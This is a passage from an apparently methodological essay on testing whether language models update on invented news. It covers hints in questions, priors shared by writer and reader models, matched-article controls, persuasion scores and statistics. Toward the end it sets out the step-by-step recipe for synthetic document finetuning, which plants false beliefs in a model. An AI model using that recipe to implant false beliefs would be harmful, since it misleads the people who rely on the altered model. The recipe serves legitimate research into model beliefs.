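Some of Jeripity Venkata's false sentences also support the second reading. One made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all but about four of the 450 sentences, so it probably accepted most of the absurd ones. The model was more likely treating these as part of the exercise than updating sensibly on evidence.

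The best evidence for the first reading comes from the model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read these activations, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. For all but the most egregious prompted facts, the probes mostly classified the false version as true and the original as false. This suggests that the prompt changed more than the wording of the answers. But the probes may be detecting what counts as true within the prompt, which could also change when a model plays along. In a smaller model, stricter probes trained specifically to find a difference could still tell prompted false facts from true ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that this difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the prompted facts.

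When an article contradicts a fact the model has learned well, the model is probably playing along. That explanation is weaker for plausible future events, because the model has no stored fact that rules them out. Nokia's move to Lyon falls in between, because the model has learned that the headquarters were in Espoo but nothing that rules out a move.

Researchers can find out how much this matters in their own test by asking each question twice, once with only the article and once with an added instruction to suppose that the article is true. A model that answers "France" both times can make the inference, whatever it believes about the article. If it answers "France" only with the instruction, it can reason from the move but doesn't accept the article by default. If it answers "Finland" both times, the instruction wasn't enough, and the researchers should check whether the model can at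 least name Lyon as the new city.

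## How the writer model's assumptions can pass for an update

A reader model that answers "France" after reading about Nokia's move to Lyon may have combined the new fact with what it knows about Lyon. It may also have got there some other way, and its score would look the same. In tests that use generated articles, this can happen in four main ways:

- The question contains the answer or a strong hint. "Which French city is now home to Nokia's headquarters?" gives away the country.
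- The reader model shares the writer model's expectations, so it can guess what the writer model invented.
- The article states the consequence, so the reader model only has to copy it.
- The reader model skips a step. It picks an answer that fits the question without checking the fact that should connect the two.

### Hints in the question and the options

Researchers trying to make a question clearer can give away its answer. NeoQA's event outlines sometimes had vague dates such as "early June", so Glockner and colleagues told the writer model to state in the question how to interpret such dates. Some of the model's time-span questions, which ask how long passed between two events, then gave away dates from the articles. Of the 196 time-span questions that the researchers discarded, 27 needed no evidence.

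Answer options can also hint at the right answer. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write documents and questions about invented events, then took the wrong options for each question from the answers to other questions. One question asks who left instructions for building a steeple. The options are "William Linton", "The Source", "Western and Eastern" and "Raising the Brow: The Brow Society's Legacy", and only the first is plainly a person. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions.

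An option's length can also hint that it is correct. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), models wrote multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts. For most of them, when they had first written a paragraph about the concept, the right option was the longest of the four in more than half the questions.

### Guessing what the writer model invented

Without any articles, GPT-4 Turbo answered 24.4 percent of NeoQA's time-span questions correctly, no better than random guessing among four options, but it answered 53.6 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly. These percentages are consistent with samples of 250 questions of each type. In a sample that size, random guessing would rarely score more than about five points above or below 25 percent.

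The time-span questions are a useful comparison because they come from the same events and the same writer model. Expectations about how the world works can help answer questions about someone's motives or the public's reaction, but they don't help with the number of days between two invented events, because the dates could easily have been different.

Glockner and colleagues checked the multi-hop questions that GPT-4 Turbo got right and found no obvious giveaways. They suggest that the model benefited from sharing a token distribution with GPT-4o, which wrote the dataset. This means that both models assign high probability to the same words, so GPT-4o would tend to write the option it rated as likely, and GPT-4 Turbo would then favour the same one.

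The three published examples suggest there may be more than one reason. One question asks which problem, mentioned by a clinic administrator, an app could ease. The right option is a shortage of resources after slow detection of norovirus outbreaks, and the other three are about privacy or encryption. A clinic administrator seems most likely to mention the outbreaks, so common sense may be enough to pick the right option. Another question asks for the name of an artwork by someone who had adapted her work to use sustainable materials. The answer is "Rebirth in Motion", which a model might associate with recycling. The third asks how much voter turnout rose in a pilot scheme. Nothing obvious favours 35 percent over 15, 28 or 45, so the model may just have picked it by chance.

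Their explanation remains a hypothesis. Both models come from OpenAI, and Glockner and colleagues didn't repeat the test with another developer's model. The result also doesn't distinguish habits of wording that the two models share from ordinary expectations about how events unfold. This matters when choosing a writer model, because a different model might not share the habits of wording, but even a human journalist would probably write that the unions opposed Nokia's move.

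#### Models answering one another's invented questions

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues tested this across developers. Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families wrote 8,840 questions on 17 college subjects. For half the questions, the model made up a concept and asked about it directly. For the other half, it first wrote a textbook paragraph about a made-up concept, then a question that the paragraph would answer. The models then answered their own and one another's questions without seeing the paragraphs.

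Excluding refusals, they chose the intended answer for 54 percent of the direct questions and 86 percent of the questions based on a paragraph. The second figure is more worrying for news-based tests, because a writer model usually writes the event before the questions. Always choosing the longest option would have scored below 86 percent.

The researchers also tested a simple version of the explanation based on word probabilities. They gave four open models each question without its options and measured the probability each model assigned to each option as a reply. The most probable option was correct for about a third of the direct questions and roughly half of the others. The models did much better when given all four options together, so they probably also compared the options with one another.

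Common sense is unlikely to explain all of this either. Three AI researchers guessed the answers to 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models, though three people are a very small sample. Most models from before ChatGPT scored close to chance, including one with 20 billion parameters. Newer base models did well without any chat training, so Zhou, Xiong and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from the pretraining text.

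The tests included short stories but not news articles. One question asks what message was hidden in an antique locket, and the intended answer is "A secret code". Models chose the intended answer for 58 percent of questions about details of a story they hadn't seen, close to GPT-4 Turbo's score on NeoQA. An invented plot may be harder to predict than an invented textbook definition, but the models still guessed correctly far more often than chance would predict.

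#### Choosing a reader model from another family

Using writer and reader models from different families helps somewhat. On the direct questions in *Shared Imagination*, models tended to do best on questions from their own family, but every pairing of models averaged above chance. On the questions based on a paragraph, the same few strong models did slightly better than the rest, almost regardless of which model wrote the questions.

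Results from other tasks are mixed on whether models do better on material from their own family. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compared four families on finding anomalies in text. Models from the writer's family scored about the same on average as other models, and no family did best on its own questions. In *DevBench* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 coding problems, and the advantage for models from the same developer was small and not statistically significant. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found a bias in translation from Bemba and Aymara into English. Models rated themselves too favourably on texts they had written, and each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts.

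The two results without a family advantage don't rule out that the questions are easy to guess. They compare models from the writer's family with other models, so if every model shares the same expectation, the difference will be zero however easy the questions are. *DevBench* similarly warns that code models share much of their training data, a problem that using several writer models can't fix.

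Researchers still disagree about how similar different models' open-ended writing is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that it is strikingly similar, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that the earlier paper's measure counted too many responses as similar. Between 20 and 32 percent of response pairs that expressed different ideas passed the similarity threshold, though ordinary pairs of responses to the same prompt passed two to three times as often. When asked for a metaphor about time, models clearly favoured one and gave many others less often. If invented news follows the same pattern, a reader model that guesses the most typical reaction will often be right.

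### Learning the writer model's habits in training

Training on generated documents can also teach a reader model what the writer model tends to write. FictionalQA provides the best evidence for this. It covers 100 invented events, with 15 documents per event (including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries) and five questions per document.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried to remove guessable questions before training any models. GPT-4o, which had written the material, attempted each question both blind, with only the question, and informed, with the source document as well. For their experiments, the researchers kept only the questions it couldn't answer blind and removed duplicates, which left 3,036 of the 7,500 questions. Because the drop includes duplicates, it doesn't show how many questions GPT-4o could guess.

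The filter also misses some guessable questions. GPT-4o had to answer without seeing any options and was told to say so if it didn't know. A question can pass this test and still be easy to guess once it has four options.

The researchers then trained open models on a mixture of 5 percent fictional documents and 95 percent ordinary web text. In one experiment, they trained on the documents about two thirds of the events and held back all documents about the rest. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer from four options.

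| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved by 13.4 percentage points on events it had read about and by 12.9 points on events it hadn't. A smaller model trained only on web text showed no such improvement, so the fictional documents were responsible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models seem to learn mainly "distributionally, not atomically", meaning that they learn what this kind of fiction is like more than its separate facts.

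The poor answer options explain part of this. The model had initially preferred "Western and Eastern" in more than a quarter of the questions it learned to answer. But when the researchers left out the cases where it had dropped that option, the model still learned 21 percent of the questions it first got wrong about events in the training documents, and 19 percent of those about other events.

It would also be easy to mistake the model's higher score on questions whose answers appear in the source document for memory of that document. For events in the training documents, the model learned 35 percent of these questions and 12 percent of the rest. The figures were nearly the same, at 32 and 12 percent, for events left out of training, whose source documents the model had never seen.

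The experiment doesn't rule out that models can learn facts from generated documents, because the model saw only a few documents per event and the researchers suspect that documents about different events overlap more than they intended. But if they had tested only the events in the training documents, they could easily have taken the whole 13-point gain as evidence that the model had learned the facts.

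### Consequences stated in the article

In ParallelEvents, the articles may already contain answers to the causal questions, which ask about an event's effects.

Zheng and colleagues trained models with SYNAPSE, a method that uses the articles along with pairs of better and worse answers. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 84 percent of the causal questions correctly, but only 44 percent of the multi-hop questions. A multi-hop question has an exact answer, such as a name or a date, while a causal answer only has to give a relevant cause and the right trend. Many trends are predictable, and in one of the researchers' examples, insurance premiums rise after a disaster, as most people would expect.

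They argue that the gains don't come from the training data resembling the test. Ordinary finetuning on the same articles and questions did no better than putting facts in the prompt, so the resemblance alone wasn't enough. This is good evidence that the training method matters, but it doesn't show whether the model is reasoning from the event or recalling a consequence that an article stated.

The model could also be giving a guess it would otherwise have held back. Models with the facts in the prompt often declined to answer causal questions, and SYNAPSE trains models not to decline unnecessarily. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models declining less often and giving predictions they could already make.

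Some evidence suggests that copying is not the whole explanation. When Zheng and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B retrieve from the same generated material instead of training on it, the model answered only 39 percent of the causal questions correctly, and the two other models scored below 20 percent. Having the material available was not enough to answer most of the questions, although the retrieval step may have missed the relevant passages.

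A small result from the same benchmark suggests that models can answer some causal questions without knowing about the event. Four methods that edit a model's weights directly failed to add the new events and often produced incoherent text. Yet three of them scored about 13 percent on causal questions, higher than their scores on questions about single facts. These scores are too low to prove much, but they are what one would expect if a few of the trends were easy to guess.

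### Answering without the connecting fact

A multi-hop question should require every step in its reasoning, but a model can sometimes find the answer without one of them. One NeoQA question refers to an investigative piece linked to the hashtag #SourcingScandal and asks what its author questioned about an ethical certification programme. One article identifies the author as the food blogger Selvia Renek. Another reports that Renek doubted that the programme was robust enough.

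Glockner and colleagues removed the articles that contained the first link, leaving no evidence that Renek wrote the investigative piece, so the right choice became "unanswerable". They tested seven open models from the Phi and Qwen 2.5 families this way. When the models made a mistake, they usually gave the answer that would have been right with all the articles. The share of errors of this kind ranged from 69.7 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B to 90.7 percent in Qwen 2.5 14B. Choosing at random among the six wrong options would have produced a share of about 17 percent.

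These are shares of the errors, not of all responses. A person might also guess that the blogger who criticised the programme had written the earlier piece. But a model that gives the same answer with and without the link may not have used the link when it was there. Six of the seven models were more likely to get a question wrong without the link if they had answered it correctly with full evidence. In a smaller sample, GPT-4 Turbo answered 88 percent of the complete multi-hop questions correctly but also struggled with the incomplete ones, recognising only 25 percent as unanswerable.

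A test about Nokia could have the same problem. Suppose one article reports Nokia's move to Lyon, and another reports that Lyon offers newly arrived companies two years of free office space. The test question is what help Nokia will receive from its new home city. A reader model given only the second article may still answer "free office space", because the article mentions no other help. If a model given both articles gives the same answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that it used the report of the move.

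Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) made such shortcuts lead to wrong answers in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They took two-step questions based on Wikipedia, changed a detail, and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs that answered the changed question. One original question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game by Bally Midway. GPT-4 correctly answered "Adam Dawes", but after the researchers added paragraphs about a similar game by Atari, it named the creator of that game's remake.

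Across the tested models, the score measuring overlap with the right answer fell by up to 45 percent of its original value. People had no difficulty with the same paragraphs, so the added text hadn't made the questions ambiguous. Newer models may be harder to mislead, since similar paragraphs in CRiT-QA lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only slightly.

### When using a prior is part of the reasoning

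A reader model needs background knowledge to work out the consequences of a fact, so not every use of a prior is cheating. For example, it has to know where Lyon is to say which country Nokia had moved to, and it has to know something about unions to predict their reaction. A consequence that can't be predicted from the new fact and ordinary knowledge would be a poor test of reasoning.

A prior is legitimate when the model combines it with the new fact to reach an answer that it wouldn't have given without the fact. If the model would have given the same answer anyway, the prior is being mistaken for an update.

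In the notation of the persuasion score, with c₀ standing for a matched article without the new fact, the prior is smuggled in if

p(a | c, q) ≈ p(a | c₀, q)

for the answer a that the researchers count as evidence of an update. The question must not state the new fact either, or the model can reason from the question alone.

Depending on the question, a model may use the same background knowledge to reason from the news or to answer without it. The question "Would Finnish unions welcome or oppose a move of Nokia's headquarters abroad?" already describes the move, so a model that expects unions to oppose such moves doesn't need the article. The question "Are relations between Nokia and the Finnish unions better or worse than a year ago?" doesn't mention a move. If the model answers "worse" only after reading that the headquarters have moved to Lyon, it has combined its knowledge of unions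 with the news. The article must leave out the unions' reaction, though, or the model could copy it.

An unchanged answer can come from sound reasoning, since a model may consider the move and correctly conclude that Lyon is still in France. Questions like this help check that a new fact hasn't changed too much, but a right answer to one isn't evidence of an update.

Many cases are mixed, because a new fact can make an already likely answer more likely. For example, most models would predict that tourism in Okinawa falls after a typhoon, whatever the article about Typhoon Kael says. A report of severe damage should raise their confidence without changing the answer. A report that the storm weakened at sea and left the hotels undamaged should make them less likely to predict a long slump. If a model predicts the same slump after both reports, its prediction is based on general knowledge about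 typhoons.

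## Tests that tell an update from a cue

The two reports about Typhoon Kael differ in one fact, so a reader model that takes the fact into account should answer differently after each. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison for any counterfactual fact by asking a model the same question after each of several different texts.

For Nokia, the question can again be "Are relations between Nokia and the Finnish unions better or worse than a year ago?", and the new fact implies the answer "worse".

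### Seven versions of the prompt

| Text before the question | Nokia example | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No article | The question alone | The model would have answered "worse" anyway |
| Bare fact | One sentence saying that Nokia has moved its headquarters from Espoo to Lyon | The model needed the surrounding story, which may contain the answer |
| Article with the fact | A report of the move | None on its own |
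| Matched article without the fact | The same report, except that Nokia renews the lease on an office in Lyon | Any business news about Nokia and these cities would have had the same effect |
| Matched article with a rival fact | The same report, except that the board rejects the move and guarantees the jobs in Espoo | The model reacts to words such as "headquarters", whatever the article says about them |
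| Entity background alone | Nokia's founding date, share listing and number of staff | The background points to the answer |
| Article by another writer model | A report of the move by another developer's model | The result depends on one writer model's wording |

The version with no article is the easiest to run, and it also shows whether the reader model had learned the original fact. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters who wrote various books, without any false statement in the prompt, the models got none right, so a model like these that repeats a false author from its prompt isn't overriding a fact it had learned.

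A no-article condition is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the fact, though, because almost any text can change an answer. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models dropped their stored answer more than 60 percent of the time when given a passage, even an irrelevant one. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a sentence becomes more probable as an answer just because it appears in the prompt, whether or not it is true. Accuracy fell even when the sentence was the model's own earlier answer.

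The matched article controls for this by giving the model something similar to read. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested forecasts by five recent models and found that a genuine article changed the forecast about a third as often as an invented one in the same position.

Testing the bare fact helps researchers detect copying that a comparison with the matched article can miss. Suppose the writer model adds that the unions are furious about the move. The matched article leaves that sentence out because it makes no sense without the move, so researchers comparing the two articles would attribute the model's answer to the fact even if the model had copied it from that sentence. A bare statement of the fact has no such detail to copy. If it changes the answer about as much as the article does, copying is unlikely to be the main explanation. If only the article changes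 the answer, the story may have made the fact more believable or it may have given away the answer, and the researchers need to reread it.

An article written by a different model is a weaker control. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on the first model's wording. If the effect remains, it may still come from predictable details that both models included, since models from different developers make many of the same predictions.

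The prompts with and without the article must otherwise be identical, including the question and the instructions, because wording alone can change the answers. Researchers should also count refusals separately, because a model may decline to answer more often without the article.

### Writing the matched articles

The simplest method is to write one article with a gap where the fact goes, then fill the gap in different ways, much as MemoReason fills one template with real or invented names. For the Nokia test, the opening could be:

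> Nokia's board announced on Tuesday that it has [moved the company's headquarters from Espoo to Lyon / renewed the lease on an office in Lyon / rejected a plan to move the headquarters from Espoo to Lyon and guaranteed the jobs in Espoo for ten years].

The rest of the article must fit all three versions. It can include the founding date, the share listing and a remark about competition in the telecoms market, but not the reasons for the move.

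The version without the fact should still mention Lyon. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of control and calls it *lexical control*. When the false answer is New York, the control is a neutral sentence such as "New York is a city". If the neutral sentence changes the model's answer as much as a sentence asserting the false fact does, the model is reacting to the name.

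The tone should match too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read long texts on political subjects, and their stated beliefs shifted even when the researchers had masked the sentences most relevant to the survey questions. Those sentences alone had less effect than the full texts. A gloomy article about Nokia could therefore make "worse" more likely without reporting anything about the unions or the headquarters.

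Position is easier to control. Nguyen and colleagues found that contradictory information influenced a model more at the start or end of a context than in the middle, so a test should put the new fact and each of its replacements in the same position.

Real news stories explain what happened and why, but an article with a gap mostly can't, because those passages change when the fact changes. Researchers who want more natural articles can have the writer model produce each version separately, with the same entities, length and tone. Each version will then have its own accidental cues, so they should average the results over several articles per version.

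### Calculating the effect of the fact

The effect of the fact is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(implied answer | article with the fact) − P(implied answer | matched article without it)

For open models, researchers can usually read these probabilities from the model's output. For other models, they can ask the question many times and count how often each answer appears.

Suppose the reader model answers "worse" 55 percent of the time with no article, 70 percent with the matched article and 85 percent with the article about the move. These figures are invented, but they show how much the choice of baseline matters:

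- The raw score is 85 percent.
- The gain over no article is 85 − 55, or 30 points.
- The effect of the fact is 85 − 70, or 15 points.

Half of the 30-point gain comes from reading an article about Nokia that doesn't mention a move. If the founding date, share listing and number of staff in the background version raise "worse" from 55 to 66 percent on their own, most of the first 15 points probably come from that background.

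A small effect doesn't always mean that the model ignored the fact. If the model already answers "worse" 97 percent of the time after the matched article, the effect can't exceed 3 percentage points. The question of whether unions would oppose a move abroad has this problem. Researchers should test the questions without an article early on and replace any that the model nearly always answers the way the fact implies.

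### Adding a fact that should reverse the answer

A 15-point effect could still come from a cue in the sentence that reports the fact. The matched article mentions Lyon but not a change of headquarters, and the model may associate the word "headquarters" with disputes. The rival fact tests for this because it uses nearly the same words but should make "better" the more likely answer.

The table shows how often two imaginary reader models answer "worse".

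| Text before the question | Reader that updates | Reader that follows cues |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 55% | 55% |
| Matched article without the move | 70% | 70% |
| Article with the move | 85% | 85% |
| Matched article in which the board rejects the move | 25% | 83% |

Both readers show the same 15-point effect. After the rival article, the first answers "worse" much less often, while the second answers almost as it did after the report of the move.

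In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) found real models that behaved like the second reader. They gave models the sentence "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them", followed by "Families would feed cats with", and checked whether "cabbages" was more probable than "fish". In another version, the second sentence began "In reality, families feed cats with", which makes "fish" the right answer even though the text still contains "vegetarians".

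Across a large set of generated examples, RoBERTa, a model from 2019, preferred answers like "cabbages" 47.2 percent of the time without the first sentence and 61.4 percent of the time with it. Most of that 14-point rise came from the cue word, because the figure was still 57.3 percent when the text returned to reality. GPT-3 did much better, and its figure fell from 71.3 to 28.0 percent when the text returned to reality. On a smaller set of examples adapted from a psychology experiment, however, it fell only from 68.8 to 56.2 percent. These models are old, and current ones are probably much better at following such sentences. The design is still useful, because without the reversed version, RoBERTa's 14-point rise would have been mistaken for reasoning.

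Not every question has a rival fact available. If one article reports a move to Lyon, which implies "France", the natural rival is a move to another country, such as a move to Turin, which implies "Italy". A model that answers "France" after the first article and "Italy" after the second must have used the city's name.

### Measuring how far the answers move

The effect formula follows one answer. Du and colleagues offer two measures that take in all the possible answers. Statisticians know the first, the persuasion score ψ(c) of a context c, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the article about the move, "worse" goes from 55 to 85 percent and "better" from 45 to 15 percent, so the score is

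0.85 × log(0.85 / 0.55) + 0.15 × log(0.15 / 0.45) ≈ 0.21 nats

For the updating reader, the rival article scores about 0.19 nats. The two scores are close even though the answers moved in opposite directions.

The *susceptibility score* measures how easily contexts in general change the answer to a question about a particular entity. It is the average persuasion score, with each context weighted by its probability:

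χ = sum over contexts c of p(c) × ψ(c)

If the article about the move and the rival article are the only two contexts and equally likely, the updating reader's susceptibility is the average of 0.21 and 0.19, or about 0.20 nats. Susceptibility is zero, its minimum, when context never affects the answer. Its maximum is the entropy of the answers, a measure of their uncertainty, which is about 0.69 nats here. A model would reach that maximum if each context fully determined its answer.

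The formal definition of the persuasion score uses the average answer over all the contexts as its baseline. In the invented figures, the updating reader's answers of 85 and 25 percent average to 55 percent, the same as its answer with no article. The cue-following reader's answers average 84 percent, and its susceptibility is only about 0.0004 nats. If its scores were measured against its answers with no article, they would average 0.19 nats, and it would look almost as responsive as the updating reader. Researchers who report these scores should therefore state which baseline they used.

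Neither score measures whether the model shifted towards the right answer. A third reader might answer "worse" 25 percent of the time after the move and 85 percent of the time after the board rejects it. Its answers would shift in the wrong direction, but its susceptibility would also be 0.20 nats.

Du and colleagues found a weak link between a context's persuasion score and the model's answer in their own tests. They compared contexts that got Pythia 6.9B to give the context's answer with contexts that didn't. The first group clearly had higher scores in 59 percent of the subject areas for open-ended questions, but in only 34 percent for yes-or-no questions.

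The scores also depend on how researchers estimate them. Nobody can list every possible context, so Du and colleagues sampled 600 for each kind of fact, and a different sample might give different scores. They looked only at the first token of each answer, so the scores can't distinguish between answers that begin with the same token.

Nguyen and colleagues designed their *targeted persuasion score* to include direction. In its basic form, it is the probability of a chosen answer with the context minus the probability without it, so it runs from −1 to 1. The article about the move scores 0.30 for "worse" and the rival article scores −0.30. These scores compare each article with no article. Using the matched article as the baseline instead gives the effect of the fact. The score also detects changes in probability when the most likely answer stays the same. In the invented Nokia figures, "worse"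 is the most likely answer with no article, with the matched article and with the report of the move, so a test that recorded only the top answer would find no effect.

### Questions that should change, stay the same or have no answer

A set of questions whose answers all change rewards a model that changes everything. A Nokia test could therefore mix three types of question, as Tighidet and colleagues did in MemoReason:

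| Type | Question | Right answer after the article |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with the fact | Are relations between Nokia and the Finnish unions better or worse than a year ago? | Worse |
| Stays the same | In which city does Ericsson have its headquarters? | Stockholm |
| Can't be answered | How many people work at Nokia's new head office? | The article doesn't say |

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives its writer model useful rules for questions of the first type. The right answer to each question must depend on whether the event has happened, and the question must not mention or allude to the event. If the model can't meet these conditions, it should return nothing.

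Another of its rules is that two of the four answer options should be plausible, depending on the event, and the other two clearly wrong. A model that can rule out the wrong ones has a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly, so researchers should compare its score with 50 percent rather than 25 percent.

Unanswerable questions work best when they closely resemble answerable ones. Glockner and colleagues made theirs by editing answerable questions. For example, one version of the question about Selvia Renek's doubts has a false premise, asking what she questioned about the certification programme's cost. Another adds an unsupported detail by asking about the programme's ability to address exploitative labour practices. Qwen 2.5 32B, the best of the seven open models they tested, recognised only 38.6 percent of the false premises and 26.7 percent of the unsupported details.

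Zheng and colleagues wrote 258 unanswerable questions for ParallelEvents. Some are about other events in or after the same period, and some are about details missing from the generated material, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. These are probably easier to recognise as unanswerable than a slightly altered question, because nothing in the material resembles an answer.

### A score for answering and declining

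A model that always answers will do well on the answerable questions and fail all the others. Glockner and colleagues combine the two results in their *answer deflection tradeoff score*, where "deflection" means declining to answer. If A is the accuracy on answerable questions and D is the share of unanswerable ones that the model correctly declines, the score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × A × D / (A + D)

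Qwen 2.5 32B averages about 73.8 percent for A and 41.5 percent for D, weighted by the number of questions of each type. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 73.8 × 41.5 / (73.8 + 41.5), or about 53. Phi-3 mini, a much smaller model, has about 52.8 percent for A and 7.3 percent for D. Its ordinary average would be 30, but its harmonic mean is 13, because a high A can't make up for a very low D. For the same reason, a model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

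Papers should report the two parts alongside the score, because the score can rise while the answers get worse. When Glockner and colleagues had Phi-3 mini write out its reasoning before answering, its score rose from 12.9 to 41.9, but its accuracy on answerable multi-hop questions fell from 79.8 to 53.8 percent because it declined to answer far more often.

The score also can't replace the comparison with a matched article, because a model gets the same credit on an answerable question whether it reasons to the answer or correctly guesses what the writer model invented. The unanswerable questions penalise this guessing only when it leads the model to answer where it should decline.

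### Grading the answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but the options can contain clues to the answer. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but usually need another language model to judge the responses. Tighidet and colleagues first checked each response for an exact match with the right answer and sent only the rest to the judge. The judge agreed with people on all 200 randomly chosen examples, but a judge that is wrong 1.5 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in 200 examples.

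Grading instructions can also shift the results. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) measured how often a false passage changed the answers of three open models. Grading the same stored answers under different instructions changed the rates by 1 to 3 percentage points. A shift that size could account for all of a 3-point effect, though it hardly matters for a 15-point one.

If the judge makes the same mistakes in every version of the test, they largely cancel out when researchers subtract one result from another. But a judge that grades the versions differently can bias the comparison. For example, it might grade a response higher for mentioning the move, because that makes the response sound well informed. Researchers should hide from the judge which article the reader model saw and check a sample of its grades for each version separately.

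Predictions are especially hard to grade. Zheng and colleagues' rule for questions about consequences requires a relevant cause and the right trend. A response that attributes the poor relations between Nokia and the unions to years of job cuts might therefore pass without using the new fact. For such questions, the judge could record the predicted direction and the stated cause separately.

### Counting events as well as questions

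Ten questions about one article are not ten independent tests. If the article contains an accidental cue, it may affect all ten answers.

Suppose researchers invent 20 events and ask ten questions about each. The reader model gives the implied answer to 85 percent of the 200 questions after the articles with the facts and to 70 percent after the matched articles. If all the answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 15-point effect would be about 8 points either way. To allow for clustering, survey researchers divide the number of questions by

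1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of questions per event and r is the correlation between answers about the same event. With a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, and the 200 questions are worth about 54 independent ones. The interval widens to about 15 points either way, so there may be no effect at all.

Inventing more events helps much more than writing more questions about each. With 100 events and two questions per event, the total is still 200 questions, but the interval narrows to about 9 points either way. (These calculations treat the two sets of answers as unrelated. Comparing the same questions in both versions usually gives a narrower interval.)

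Tighidet and colleagues use a *bootstrap* that resamples whole documents, which avoids the need to estimate the correlation. For the Nokia test, this would mean drawing events at random with replacement, keeping all the questions and articles for each event together, and recalculating the effect. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results gives the interval.

The smallest ParallelEvents test has 48 questions, all about one event. On questions about consequences, Zheng and colleagues' training method had no statistically significant advantage in this test, although it did in the tests with 15 or more events. Even a significant result on the 48 questions would have applied only to that one event.

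### What the controls leave open

If a reader model passes every test, the new fact very likely caused the change in its answers. To pass, the model must answer "worse" more often after the article about the move than after the matched article, and less often after the rival article. It must also still place Ericsson in Stockholm, and the result must hold for many events and two writer models.

It's still unclear whether 15 points is the right amount. In a small artificial world, researchers can calculate how much an answer should change, but nobody knows how much a move to Lyon should lower one's opinion of Nokia's relations with the unions. A change of 40 points may be too large.

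The controls also don't show how the model got from the fact to the answer. It may have inferred that the move threatens jobs in Espoo and that the unions would object, or it may have learned from many news stories that unions complain when a head office leaves, and so gone from the fact to the answer in one step. More unusual facts can help distinguish the two. If the article reports that the unions own a large share of the new office building in Lyon, a model that relies on the usual pattern will probably still answer "worse".

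These tests also cannot settle whether the model believes the fact. A model that only supposes that Nokia has moved should show the same 15-point effect and the same reversal after the rival article. To look for signs of the difference, Sutradhar and Roger ask questions that take the true fact for granted, so that a model holding the false one has to contradict the user. For Nokia, the user might ask for a hotel within walking distance of the company's head office in Espoo. A model that recommends one without mentioning the move has either not accepted the article or not seen that it matters here. A model that replies that the head office is now in Lyon has applied the fact without a reminder, but one that only supposes the move but applies it consistently would do the same, so some researchers also examine the model's internal states.

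## Training on the articles instead of showing them

Researchers can also train the reader model on articles about Nokia's move and then question it with no article in the prompt. The model can't copy the answer from the prompt, so if it now answers "Lyon", its stored knowledge has changed. But the model may also learn other details from the articles, such as a union protest that the writer model predicted, and researchers can't find these details by rereading the prompt.

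### How synthetic document finetuning works

The standard recipe for synthetic document finetuning (SDF) comes from Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. For Nokia, it would go like this:

1. The researchers supply a universe context in which Nokia has moved to Lyon.
2. From this they produce a set of key facts, such as "Nokia's headquarters are in Lyon".
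3. For each key fact, a writer model lists types of document that might mention it, such as press releases, relocation guides and business textbooks.
4. It turns each type into specific ideas, such as a guide to Lyon's schools for Nokia families.
5. It writes several documents for each idea.
6. It critiques and revises each document to make it more realistic and consistent.
7. The researchers finetune the reader model to predict the documents word by word, as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

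Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step made a large difference. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the writer model had not received the universe context when it wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

Slocum and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary web pages to the training data and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. The model sees the marker but doesn't learn to predict it. Both additions make the model less likely to bring up the fact when it isn't relevant. The documents average about 500 tokens, and a full set of 40,000 cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models typically began to adopt a fact at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible facts benefited from more.

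With more documents, the model is trained more often on any unintended assumptions that the articles contain alongside the counterfactual fact. If one document in 200 mentions that Finnish unions oppose Nokia's move, a model trained on 40,000 documents is still trained on that claim 200 times.

Guessable questions also remain a problem. Wang and colleagues asked four-option questions about each inserted fact, and even models that hadn't been trained on those facts scored above 25 percent, because the phrasing sometimes hinted at the answer. Subtracting the untrained model's score doesn't fully solve this, because in FictionalQA, training on invented events also improved a model's answers about events it had never read about.

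### Whether models use and defend what they learned

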